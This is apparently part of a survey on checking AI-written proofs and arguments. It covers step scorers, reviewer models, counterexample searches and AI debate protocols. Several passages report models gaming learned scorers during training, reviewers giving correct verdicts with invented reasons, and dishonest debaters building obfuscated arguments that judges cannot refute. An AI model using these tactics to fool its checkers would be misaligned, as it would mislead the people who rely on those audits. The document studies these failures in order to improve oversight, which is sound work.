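The columns measure different things, so their scores can't be compared. The ProcessBench column is the $F_1$ above, multiplied by 100. The Hard2Verify column is balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. The PRMBench column is accuracy at identifying the first error. On LeanPRM-Bench, a held-out set of 200 proofs from the LeanPRM project, a model gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly.

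*Hard2Verify* (2025), probably the benchmark most relevant to the arguments overseers now face, collects leading models' answers to recent Olympiad problems, favouring open-ended questions. The untrained model scored below the 50 expected from random guessing, perhaps partly because its misformatted answers count as wrong. Training on Lean's labels helped more than training on human ones, but the small scorer was still 8 to 13 points behind the commercial models. Even Fable 5.1's score of 86 means its miss rate and false alarm rate on whole solutions average 14%.

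ProcessBench may no longer separate strong models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on it in 2024, higher than any model in the table, though with a different prompt. The later models are far more capable, so the remaining gap probably has more to do with instructions and disputed labels than with skill at finding errors. PRMBench barely distinguishes the models. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters scores only six points below Fable 5.1.

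LeanPRM-Bench shows a weakness of judging arguments step by step. One of its proofs sets up an inequality, introduces a symbol for a sum and then stops without proving the theorem. All four commercial models accepted all 19 steps, which is understandable because no step is false. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the final step states the conclusion the argument was supposed to reach.

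The small scorers also helped only modestly in choosing between proofs. When picking from 16 attempts at an Olympiad-level problem, the scorer trained on LeanPRM chose a fully correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for picking at random. The scorer trained on PRM800K did so 33.2% of the time. It accepted about 79% of all the proofs, though human graders had marked only about 30% as correct.

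### Disputes over which steps are wrong

Part of the difference between these tests comes from their labelling rules. PRM800K and ProcessBench ignore everything after the first error. Hard2Verify marks a later step wrong if it derives from the mistake, and LeanPRM marks all later steps wrong. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, doesn't automatically mark later steps wrong after an early error. That seems sensible for a protocol, since an instruction to label the tubes in step 5 is still fine if step 2 gives the wrong temperature.

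A checker's miss rate can depend heavily on which steps count as bad. For example, a 20-step argument might have an error at step 6 that every later step depends on, and an unrelated slip at step 15. Suppose a checker flags only those two steps. If only steps that introduce a mistake count as bad, the checker is perfect. If steps that inherit a mistake also count, there are 15 bad steps and the checker has missed 13, a step-level miss rate of 87%. PRMBench's standard score follows the first convention, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced it with first-error accuracy, which does not depend on how later steps are labelled.

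People who agree to look only for the first error can still disagree about what counts as one. LeanPRM treats a true but unjustified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. The researchers think this difference explains most of their scorer's eight-point deficit to the PRM800K version on ProcessBench. They haven't tested this directly, but they found that a related scorer placed more flags before the labelled error as its training went on. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, is stricter still in one respect, because its annotation rule is to mark a step bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. In a research proof, that rule would flag many of the most important steps even when they are correct.

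Agreement may be worse outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer a question. When a leading model audited the labels, agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The sample had few reasoning steps, and the labellers had to decide whether each one added "new useful information", which is subjective. An analyst labelling the steps of a policy report would often have to make the same kind of judgment.

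### Reasoning that corrects itself

Current models often write long working notes in which they make a mistake, notice it and go back. Prefix labels don't fit such text, because they are based on the assumption that an error is never corrected. A scorer trained on them may flag a mistake that the model corrected two lines later, which is a false alarm for anyone who cares about the conclusion. VersaPRM's rules allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake, so the scores can recover. Completion labels tend to mark bad steps as good, because a model that is good at correcting itself will reach the right answer after many of them.

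DeltaBench, a 2025 collection of long transcripts from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, was designed to test error-finding in this kind of text. The October comparison didn't include it, so the scores above are weak evidence of how well current models would do on it. An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by scoring the finished argument instead of the working notes. The finished version shouldn't contain abandoned attempts, and any mistake in it is one the author failed to correct.

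### Training a model to satisfy the scorer

Developers often use these scores as rewards, so a model can learn to write steps that score well without being right. All scorers pass some bad steps. Lightman and colleagues give an example from a probability problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, all of different colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves one back. Their scorer accepted the claim that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob's bag then holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved. Rewarding a model for steps like this will make them more common.

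*Linking Process to Outcome* reports that, as expected, training with existing scorers kept raising the reward while accuracy on the problems fell. Its own scorer was less prone to this problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that the weakness comes from using a learned judge at all. It proposes fixed checks by a program instead, but these are available only for some kinds of step.

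Another option is to use the scorer only to find the first error in wrong answers, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Save the Good Prefix*. They reward correct final answers and give the model partial credit for the steps before that error. In 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part made up 34% of the answer on average. The model gains less from inflating individual scores under this method, but the method again needs problems with known answers.

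An overseer should ask whether the developer trained the model against the same scorer that will audit it. If so, high scores are weak evidence of sound reasoning, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones that this scorer misses. A scorer that wasn't used in training is better, though it may miss some of the same errors if it learned from similar labels.

### What it costs to run

A typical scorer needs little computation because it processes the whole text once and writes nothing. A reviewer model, a general language model that writes out its criticisms, has to process the text and then write its reasoning one *token* (a word or fragment) at a time. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens read and written. For an argument of 20,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter scorer needs about a fifteenth of the computation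 that a 72-billion-parameter reviewer would use to read it and write 10,000 tokens of comments. The difference in waiting time may be larger, because models read much faster than they write.

Among models of the same generation, the one that needed less compute sometimes also scored higher. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the general Qwen2.5-72B model scored 61.2 by majority vote over eight reviews. But o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored well above both, and the Hard2Verify results suggest that large models still do better on difficult proofs.

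Scorers that write out their reasoning, such as LeanPRM's, fall somewhere in between. They are small, but each check can run to 6,656 tokens, while the Claude models in the same comparison had a budget of 16,000. A plain scorer also saves less when people review the steps it flags. It gives no reason for a low score, so the reviewer has to work out what might be wrong with each flagged step, even when the step is correct.

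## Asking a language model to review an argument

A *reviewer model* is a general language model that reads an argument and writes out its objections, rather than only scoring it as a process reward model does. A person can then check each objection against the text. A reviewer model needs no special training, works on any subject, and usually costs less than a dollar for one reading of a scientific paper. How many errors it finds depends heavily on its instructions.

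### Three instructions

The simplest instruction is to read the whole argument and decide whether it is correct. This *whole-text review* is quick, but the model isn't required to check every line, so it can miss a false statement in a confidently worded passage.

In *stepwise review*, the model has to write out each step in full and state everything the step depends on. Errors then tend to appear as steps the model can't complete. In the earlier argument about 97, it would have to write down the false rule that the last line relies on. Stepwise review takes far more computation, and the model can get stuck on a step that any specialist would accept.

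In a *counterexample search*, the model tests a theorem's statement rather than its proof by looking for a case that meets all the theorem's conditions but not its conclusion. One such case shows that the theorem is false, however good the proof looks. But the search can't detect a bad proof of a true theorem. OpenAI said that the statements in its three withdrawn papers might still be true. If they are, a search aimed at the main theorems would find nothing. To find the error, the search would have to target the false intermediate claim that the count is zero.

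### Expanding every step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, describes a stepwise method in detail. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 splits a proof into steps that each make one new assertion, copying every mathematical sentence word for word. It then writes a longer derivation of each step that follows the author's own route. The derivation may draw on three sources:

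- The local context, $\Gamma$, holds definitions, assumptions and earlier results from the proof itself, as long as they are still in force. An assumption made for one case expires when that case ends.
- Outside knowledge, $\Sigma$, holds substantial results from elsewhere. For each one, the agent must write the exact statement it uses, a proof or precise source, and why the result applies here.
- Background theory, $T$, covers routine algebra and logic.

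A step with assertion $a$ is valid if

$$\Gamma \cup \Sigma \vdash_{T} a,$$

which means that $a$ follows from the local context and outside knowledge by routine moves. The proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational goes from "$a^2$ is even" to "$a$ is even". Here $\Gamma$ contains the facts that $a$ is an integer and $a^2$ is even, and $\Sigma$ contains the rule that an integer with an even square is itself even.

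Every step starts as *open*. It becomes *verified* when the derivation is complete and every outside result has support. The agent can label a step *flawed* only if it identifies a definite fault, such as a false statement, an invalid inference, or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. A step that the agent fails to justify stays open. The agent may split an open step into smaller ones, but it may not justify it with a different proof, since the aim is to check the argument the author wrote.

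The agent then investigates each suspected flaw under a separate prompt to determine whether it makes the original sentence false or the inference invalid. If the objection concerns only wording or an unstated convention, the step's status returns to open.

The agent accepts the proof once every step is verified, and rejects it as soon as the second look confirms a flaw. It also rejects the proof after five attempts in a row that neither verify nor split a step. A rejection can therefore mean either that the agent found an error or that it got stuck. An overseer should find out which, so that they can ask the author about an open step or have a confirmed flaw corrected.

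### The test on 21 proofs

Sun tested the method on 21 machine-written proofs of problems from First Proof's first round, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Each method ran three times, and the figures below are averages over those runs. A method got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also named a faulty step. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running GPT-5.4.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
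|---|---|---|
| Whole text, GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole text, Codex with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8 |
| One sentence at a time, no record of sources | 9 | 9 |
| Full stepwise method | 8 | 10 |

Whole-text review caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs, while the full method caught all of them. All the simpler methods missed the error in one proof, by a research agent called Aletheia, in every run. The proof relied on a formula relating the Euler characteristics of two spaces. It stated the formula as a general fact, but the formula fails for the infinite spaces in question. The requirement to support every outside result seems well suited to catching such errors.

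Ten proofs are too few to show that the method rarely misses errors. If its true miss rate on invalid proofs is $p$, the chance of no misses in ten is $(1-p)^{10}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

So at 95% confidence, the result rules out only miss rates above about 26%. Running the test three times on the same proofs does little to narrow this, because the main uncertainty is how the method would do on other proofs. The method can also miss an error it usually catches. When Sun shortened the Aletheia proof and ran the agent on it ten more times, the agent accepted the bad step once. Some of its rejections were for a poor reason, objecting that the step contradicted something established earlier when the step was part of a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are expected.

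It's also unclear how much the record of sources helps. The sentence-by-sentence version drops that record but keeps the three states and the second look, and it got 18 of 21 proofs right, the same as the full method. Most of the gain over whole-text review may therefore come from reading in small pieces. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt asking for "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that its training included public material about these problems. That is plausible, but the same could be true of GPT-5.4. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed contact with First Proof material, but logs don't record everything a model learned in training.

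The full method failed to verify three valid proofs, a false alarm rate of 27% on whole arguments (95% confidence interval 6% to 61%). All three proofs relied on unstated conventions. One concerns a group inside a semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. Specialists in this area assume that such groups are *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent their elements, but the general definition doesn't require it. The agent did not add this assumption on its own and couldn't complete the proof without it. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified the proof. During that check, it raised two possible flaws. It raised one of them only because a formula it found online had a different form from the author's, and the second look dismissed that objection.

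Calling the linearity objection a "false alarm" is slightly harsh. A specialist would probably call it pedantic, but someone from another field would need to know about the assumption before applying the theorem to a group that isn't linear.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* offers more evidence that checking an argument in pieces helps. Its method rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A model checks each module while assuming that the modules it depends on are correct, and a final call uses the reported problems to judge the original proof. In tests on competition proofs, the amount of text in each check did not grow with the length of the proof, which is encouraging for arguments of several hundred steps.

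Referees had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs from First Proof's second round. One run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of them and whole-text review found 54%, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of the flags were right with either method. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed mistakes, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors with either method, even after eight runs.

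### Searching for a counterexample

In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, published a large counterexample search. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from 793 mathematical preprints and looked for explicit counterexamples. A further stage verified each one and graded its severity. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a blog post by study co-author Tim Gehrunger, summarises the work.

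| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A literal gap, though the intention is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row shows that 39 of the earlier papers had a major error, but only two of the later ones did. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had one, so the fall is probably more than chance, though its size is very uncertain. Simpler errors also fell, and that drop involves many more papers.

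Gehrunger suggests two reasons for the fall. Some authors may already run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds, which matches what colleagues have told him. Recent papers may also contain more machine-written arguments, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in those. Over a quarter of new preprints acknowledged AI use by then.

Authors may be fixing their mistakes, in which case the papers have improved, or machine-written errors may be harder to find, in which case the search now misses more of them in the kind of text an overseer wants to check. The results can't distinguish these explanations, because the share of papers with a reported error depends on both how many contain one and how many of those the search catches. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 12% of the earlier papers had a major error and the search caught half of them, giving 6%. The later 1.5% could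 mean that only 3% of papers had one and the search still caught half, or that 12% still did and the search caught an eighth.

For the same reason, one can't calculate a miss rate from a search that finds nothing. That requires running the search on theorems already known to be false and counting how many it passes. One could plant false theorems in recent human-written and machine-written papers and compare the two miss rates, which would also help decide between Gehrunger's explanations.

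Counterexamples are useful because people can check them quickly. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician, notes that a claim such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2" takes minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He says he doesn't know what the AI missed in the other papers. Some of the five flags were counterexamples, but one, in a paper he had co-written, pointed to a faulty proof of a theorem that still seems to hold. Searching for a counterexample to that theorem would not have revealed the error.

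### Right verdicts with invented reasons

A reviewer model can correctly reject an argument but give a false reason. An overseer who checks that reason will find no error there, and may then trust the argument even though its error is elsewhere.

Training can encourage this, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain. They trained a reviewer on competition proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). If the expert's score is $s$ and the reviewer's is $s'$, the reward is

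$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

The reward depends only on the score the reviewer gives, so a reviewer that gives 0 to a fatally flawed proof gets the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

To fix this, the team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the reviews. Experts graded a set of reviews on whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The team then trained the reviewer further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's grade so that it was no longer rewarded for a correct score with invented reasons. The average grade of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

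The 0.96 probably overstates how well the method works somewhat, because the meta-verifier gave the grades and the reviewer had just been trained to get high grades from it. Shao and colleagues say that experts' judgments agreed well with labels that the two kinds of check later produced together, but they give no figures.

A second model can also filter a reviewer's complaints without any training. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to flag objective mistakes in published AI papers, then had another GPT-5 call double-check each flag and discard false alarms. The researchers checked 316 remaining flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%), but considered only 86 of those mistakes potentially substantive. The same system found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in their own papers.

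Having a model review its own work in the same answer is much weaker than using a separate reviewer. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single answer tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate reviewer easily found flaws. A model's statement that it has checked its own work therefore shouldn't count as a review.

### Reviewing the same argument many times

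A reviewer model's answers vary from run to run, so an overseer can ask for several reviews. Combining them by majority vote works badly for subtle errors, which most reviews will miss. Suppose each review has an independent 30% chance of finding a certain error. The chance that at least five of nine reviews find it is only 10%, while the chance that at least one does is 96%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if the model reports a flaw in any of several reviews. In their tests on Olympiad-level proofs, majority voting made almost no difference, while this stricter rule caught more flawed proofs as the number of reviews grew. Their best version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini and at most seven checks, it caught 82% of the flawed proofs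 in a set of 1,000, compared with about 66% for a single review (calculated from the reported combined score). It accepted 85% of the sound proofs, compared with 92% for a single review. For the same number of tokens, it also gave better results than a single review with longer reasoning.

The rise in false alarms may be smaller than those figures suggest. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the objections to proofs that the benchmark had labelled correct:

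| Reviewer | Critical error the labels had missed | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The people sorting these objections had designed the method, so they had some reason to be generous. Still, most objections from the three stronger models pointed to something real, while 18 of the 20 from the small Qwen model did not. Rejecting an argument on any single flag is reasonable only if the reviewer seldom invents flaws.

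Shao and colleagues combine the two approaches when they label new proofs for training. They collect many reviews of each proof, then run the meta-verifier several times on every review that reports a problem. A complaint stands if most of those checks support it. One review is enough to raise a problem, and the vote decides only whether the problem is real, which is much easier than finding it. This makes good sense for audits too, because a problem can be confirmed even if most reviewers missed it.

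Repeating a review doesn't always find more errors. In the test on First Proof's second-round solutions, repeating whole-text review with GPT-5.5 found almost no additional errors, and repeating the modular method raised the share of errors found only from 66% to 71%. A model may lack the knowledge to recognise an error however often it reads the passage, and different models can lack the same knowledge. Repeated review can also take a lot of computation. For its hardest problems, DeepSeek's system began with 64 candidate proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision.

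### Tests on scientific papers, and what they cost

Most of the evidence outside mathematics comes from planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations or general consistency, and a panel of models judged whether each review had found them. The team tried a one-sentence request for a referee report, a 471-word prompt naming the four kinds of error, and nearly 6,000 words of detailed instructions. The table gives the results for the astrophysics papers. Brackets show the share of flags on the unaltered papers that were clearly false according to the team's checks.

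| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5% (8.7%) | 36.7% (1.0%) | 11.9% (7.0%) |
| 471 words | 68.9% (17.1%) | 52.5% (19.3%) | 20.9% (27.3%) |
| Nearly 6,000 words | 61.3% (3.4%) | 53.3% (5.2%) | 37.3% (5.6%) |

Telling the models what to look for helped them find more errors, but it also produced many more wrong flags. The longest prompt brought the number of wrong flags back down on the astrophysics papers but not on the machine-learning papers, where GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors and 13% of its flags were wrong. The 13% is a share of flags, so it isn't a false alarm rate.

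Objections to a paper's mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of objections about general issues. An overseer should be especially ready to doubt a model's claim that an equation is wrong.

Access to sources and tools helped when the reviewer used them. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to open the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. A Claude agent could have downloaded the same papers but never did. But it wrote and ran short programs to check the arithmetic, and it found 91% of the numerical errors. A reviewer told to check every citation should therefore also have to provide a record showing that it opened each source.

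Reviewer models have particular trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Reviewer models could also fail to notice that a policy analysis leaves out an obvious alternative. A checklist of what the text should contain might help, though neither study tested one on deletions.

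The model calls themselves are cheap. In the astrophysics test, a single model call cost about 50 cents a paper and took a minute or two. The Claude agent with the longest prompt cost $1.73 and took nearly nine minutes, and Skepthical cost $2.41 and took 24 minutes. Litvak paid 30 cents a paper for GPT-5.5, or about four cents for each planted error it found. Refine.ink, a commercial service, cost around $50 a paper and found 57 of the planted errors.

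Reading the output takes far more effort than generating it. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and these covered only 71 of the planted errors. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. If a person spent five minutes on each comment, going through them would take more than four hours per paper on average.

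## Finding the flaw through a dispute between models

Reading a reviewer model's comments can take a person hours. If two models argue about the text instead, the dispute can narrow to a single step, and the person has to judge only that step. This method works very well for computations. For ordinary arguments, it works if one of the models can tell roughly where the error is, or if the argument would still hold despite a few errors.

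### Halving a disputed computation

Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, have each added up the same 1,024 payments and report different totals. A judge can find where they disagree much more quickly than by redoing all 1,024 additions. The judge first asks both programs for their running total after payment 512. If the totals match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and if they differ, it arose in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each question halves the disputed stretch, and $\log_2 1024 = 10$, so ten questions isolate one addition.

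If Alice's and Bob's running totals first differ at payment 700 and stay different, the judge asks about payments 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. They agree on the total after payment 699 and disagree after payment 700, so the judge does that one addition and sees who is wrong. A computation with a million steps would take 20 questions.

Computer scientists call this arrangement *refereed delegation*. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak checker with two competing provers to work by Feige and colleagues in 1988. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed that such a protocol is practical with real cloud servers.

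Both parties must commit to their intermediate results before the search starts, or a dishonest one could invent each running total to suit the question. In *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), each party commits with a tree of *hashes*, short fingerprints that would no longer match if the party changed a result. The judge must also be able to check a single step. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version for any number of parties, in which the judge re-runs the disputed step from each party's records and eliminates everyone whose claimed result doesn't match. The protocol in *Dave* (2024) also makes a party forfeit if it runs out of time, so nobody can win by stalling.

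At least one party must also be right. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake, their totals agree and there is nothing to dispute. *Outsourcing Computation* addresses deliberate collusion by paying a large reward to a party that breaks it, but a reward doesn't help with a mistake that neither party has noticed. *Verde* (2025), which applies refereed delegation to machine-learning programs, calls for parties that are unlikely to have related faults, such as faults caused by using the same data centre. Two models from one developer could easily have related faults too.

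### AI debate

*Verde* needs a special software library so that honest parties get identical results. Nothing similar exists for written arguments. Two models that prove the same theorem will usually write different proofs, so a judge can't compare them line by line.

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *AI debate*, which doesn't require two matching records. In its recursive form, one model breaks its conclusion into sub-claims, and a critic picks one to contest. The first model then breaks down that sub-claim, and the two steps repeat until the disputed claim is simple enough for a judge to check. If every claim has four parts, five rounds narrow the dispute from the conclusion to one of $4^5 = 1{,}024$ small claims.

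*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a proposed change to a large program. The critic objects that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces through the function, the critic disputes what a library does at one point in the trace, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

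The judge may have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong one. For a computation made of $s$ elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations. The first $\log_2 s$ bits identify the step, and the other three are its two inputs and its output.

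This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the error if there is one. In the search by halving, comparing intermediate results shows which half contains the disagreement, but in a debate the critic has to know where to look.

### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, so it must contain an error, but neither can say where the error is.

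Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by making two sub-claims, that it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The critic knows that at least one of these is false but has no known fast method that can always tell which. With such a method, the critic could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and there is no known fast way to factor numbers of this size.

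Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long. Factoring is known to be hard, so a judge has no reason to expect the critic to find the error. The physics arguments were more troubling because the dishonest ones looked like honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon contains several false sub-claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

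A made-up case shows why no single sub-claim is worth attacking. Take 100 sub-claims, all of which the conclusion needs, each with an independent 3% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95,$$

so the critic is right to reject the argument. But whichever sub-claim the critic contests, it will turn out to be true 97% of the time, and the critic will lose the debate. If exactly one of the 100 is false and nobody knows which, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge would have to check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. If each sub-claim then splits into another 100 with a single hidden error, the critic's chance falls to one in 10,000.

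The judges in the physics debates had to weigh similarly small doubts. In two partly expanded argument trees, each with around 30 claims, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Obfuscation is a smaller problem when an argument is written out in full. A model can check every step of a 200-step argument, and Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check every step doesn't need an elaborate debate. The problem is more serious when a line such as "a standard computation shows" stands for thousands of unwritten steps, or when each step takes a specialist a day to check.

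### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond to obfuscated arguments by changing who has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, the *prover* answers a question and breaks the answer into sub-claims. The *estimator* gives the probability that each sub-claim is true and says how those probabilities are linked (for example, that exactly one sub-claim is false). It doesn't have to know which one is false. The prover then has to find a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim.

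In each round, the prover receives

$$w \times a \times (v - p).$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim earlier. The prover's complaint is $a$, which is $+1$ for "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The value $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. In the last round, the human judge decides $v$. In earlier rounds, $v$ is drawn at random using the estimator's own probabilities for the sub-claims, so the payoff tests whether the estimator's new answers fit its old ones. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, which makes the judge's verdict count most. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small payoff at the start that is higher when the estimator's first estimate favours the prover's answer.

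In the earlier example, exactly one of 100 sub-claims is false, with no way to tell which. The estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the prover complains that one of these figures is too low and the judge rules on it with $w = 1$, the prover gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, for an average gain of zero. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have lost this argument 99 times out of 100.

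The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of levels of sub-claims, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims.

- If the prover can break the answer into sub-claims that it can answer correctly, and the conclusion isn't too sensitive to them, an honest prover can secure an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator.
- Against any prover that answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, some estimator can hold the average payoff to $c/\rho^{d+1}$ plus a small error.

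A prover that gives wrong answers therefore earns less, even if nobody can locate its errors. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows like $2^{3q}$ when each claim has $q$ parts. That is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to break claims into a few parts at a time.

For an auditor, the protocol's main drawback is that it rewards developers' models for answering correctly but need not reveal which step of a bad argument is false. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it assumes that training lets the estimator respond well to whatever strategy the prover adopts. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because of how it defined sensitivity. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and fixed the error.

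### Whether long arguments are stable enough

The theorem's first part requires *stability*. Suppose each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and these changes can be correlated in any way. The breakdown is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of concluding that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. To overturn this conclusion, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to switch sides. Each supporting study must therefore have at least a 25% chance of switching before the conclusion is certain to fall, so $\rho = 4$.

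In a proof, by contrast, if the conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims, changing one at random gives each only a 1% chance of changing, but the conclusion always loses its support, so $\rho = 100$. In general, $\rho$ is at least the number of sub-claims the conclusion needs. A dishonest estimator can deny a sound conclusion by understating the probability of each sub-claim by one percentage point, and the prover earns almost nothing for exposing this. Breaking the proof down more gradually doesn't help. Splitting it in two gives $\rho = 2$ at each level, but reaching 1,024 steps takes ten levels, and the factors multiply to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

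So ordinary deductive arguments don't meet the assumption in any useful way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might use formal proof for mathematical sub-claims and keep prover-estimator debate for less exact ones. Empirical and policy arguments do better where they offer real alternatives. If any one of three independent lines of evidence would establish a conclusion, $\rho$ is only 1, because the conclusion fails only if all three do. But each line is usually a chain from measurements through calculations to an inference, and that chain is as fragile as a proof. Apparent alternatives can also share a premise, as the two reasons for building the reservoir did. An auditor would need the dependency graph to know how stable an analysis is.

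The protocol tends to reject arguments that aren't stable, even when they are correct. These false alarms are safer than accepting bad arguments, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know whether a proof is right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that makes the choice of sub-claim simpler. The first debater says which sub-claims are true. The critic then either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to them, or picks one at random using calculated probabilities. Suppose the debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion when most of the 99 do not. A random pick from the 66 then finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 of the 99, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so the critic can object that the conclusion is too sensitive.

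The critic catches a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho^d$ on every question. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that is one in 64, so 191 repetitions would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything could mean examining $99^3$, or nearly a million, small claims. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of checks must grow in proportion to $\rho^d$ for any protocol that learns about the claims only from the judge's answers. For a proof with 1,024 steps that its conclusion depends on, a dispute therefore saves essentially no checks over going through the steps one by one. A critic can do better only with prior information about where the error is likely to be.

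### Experiments with human and model judges

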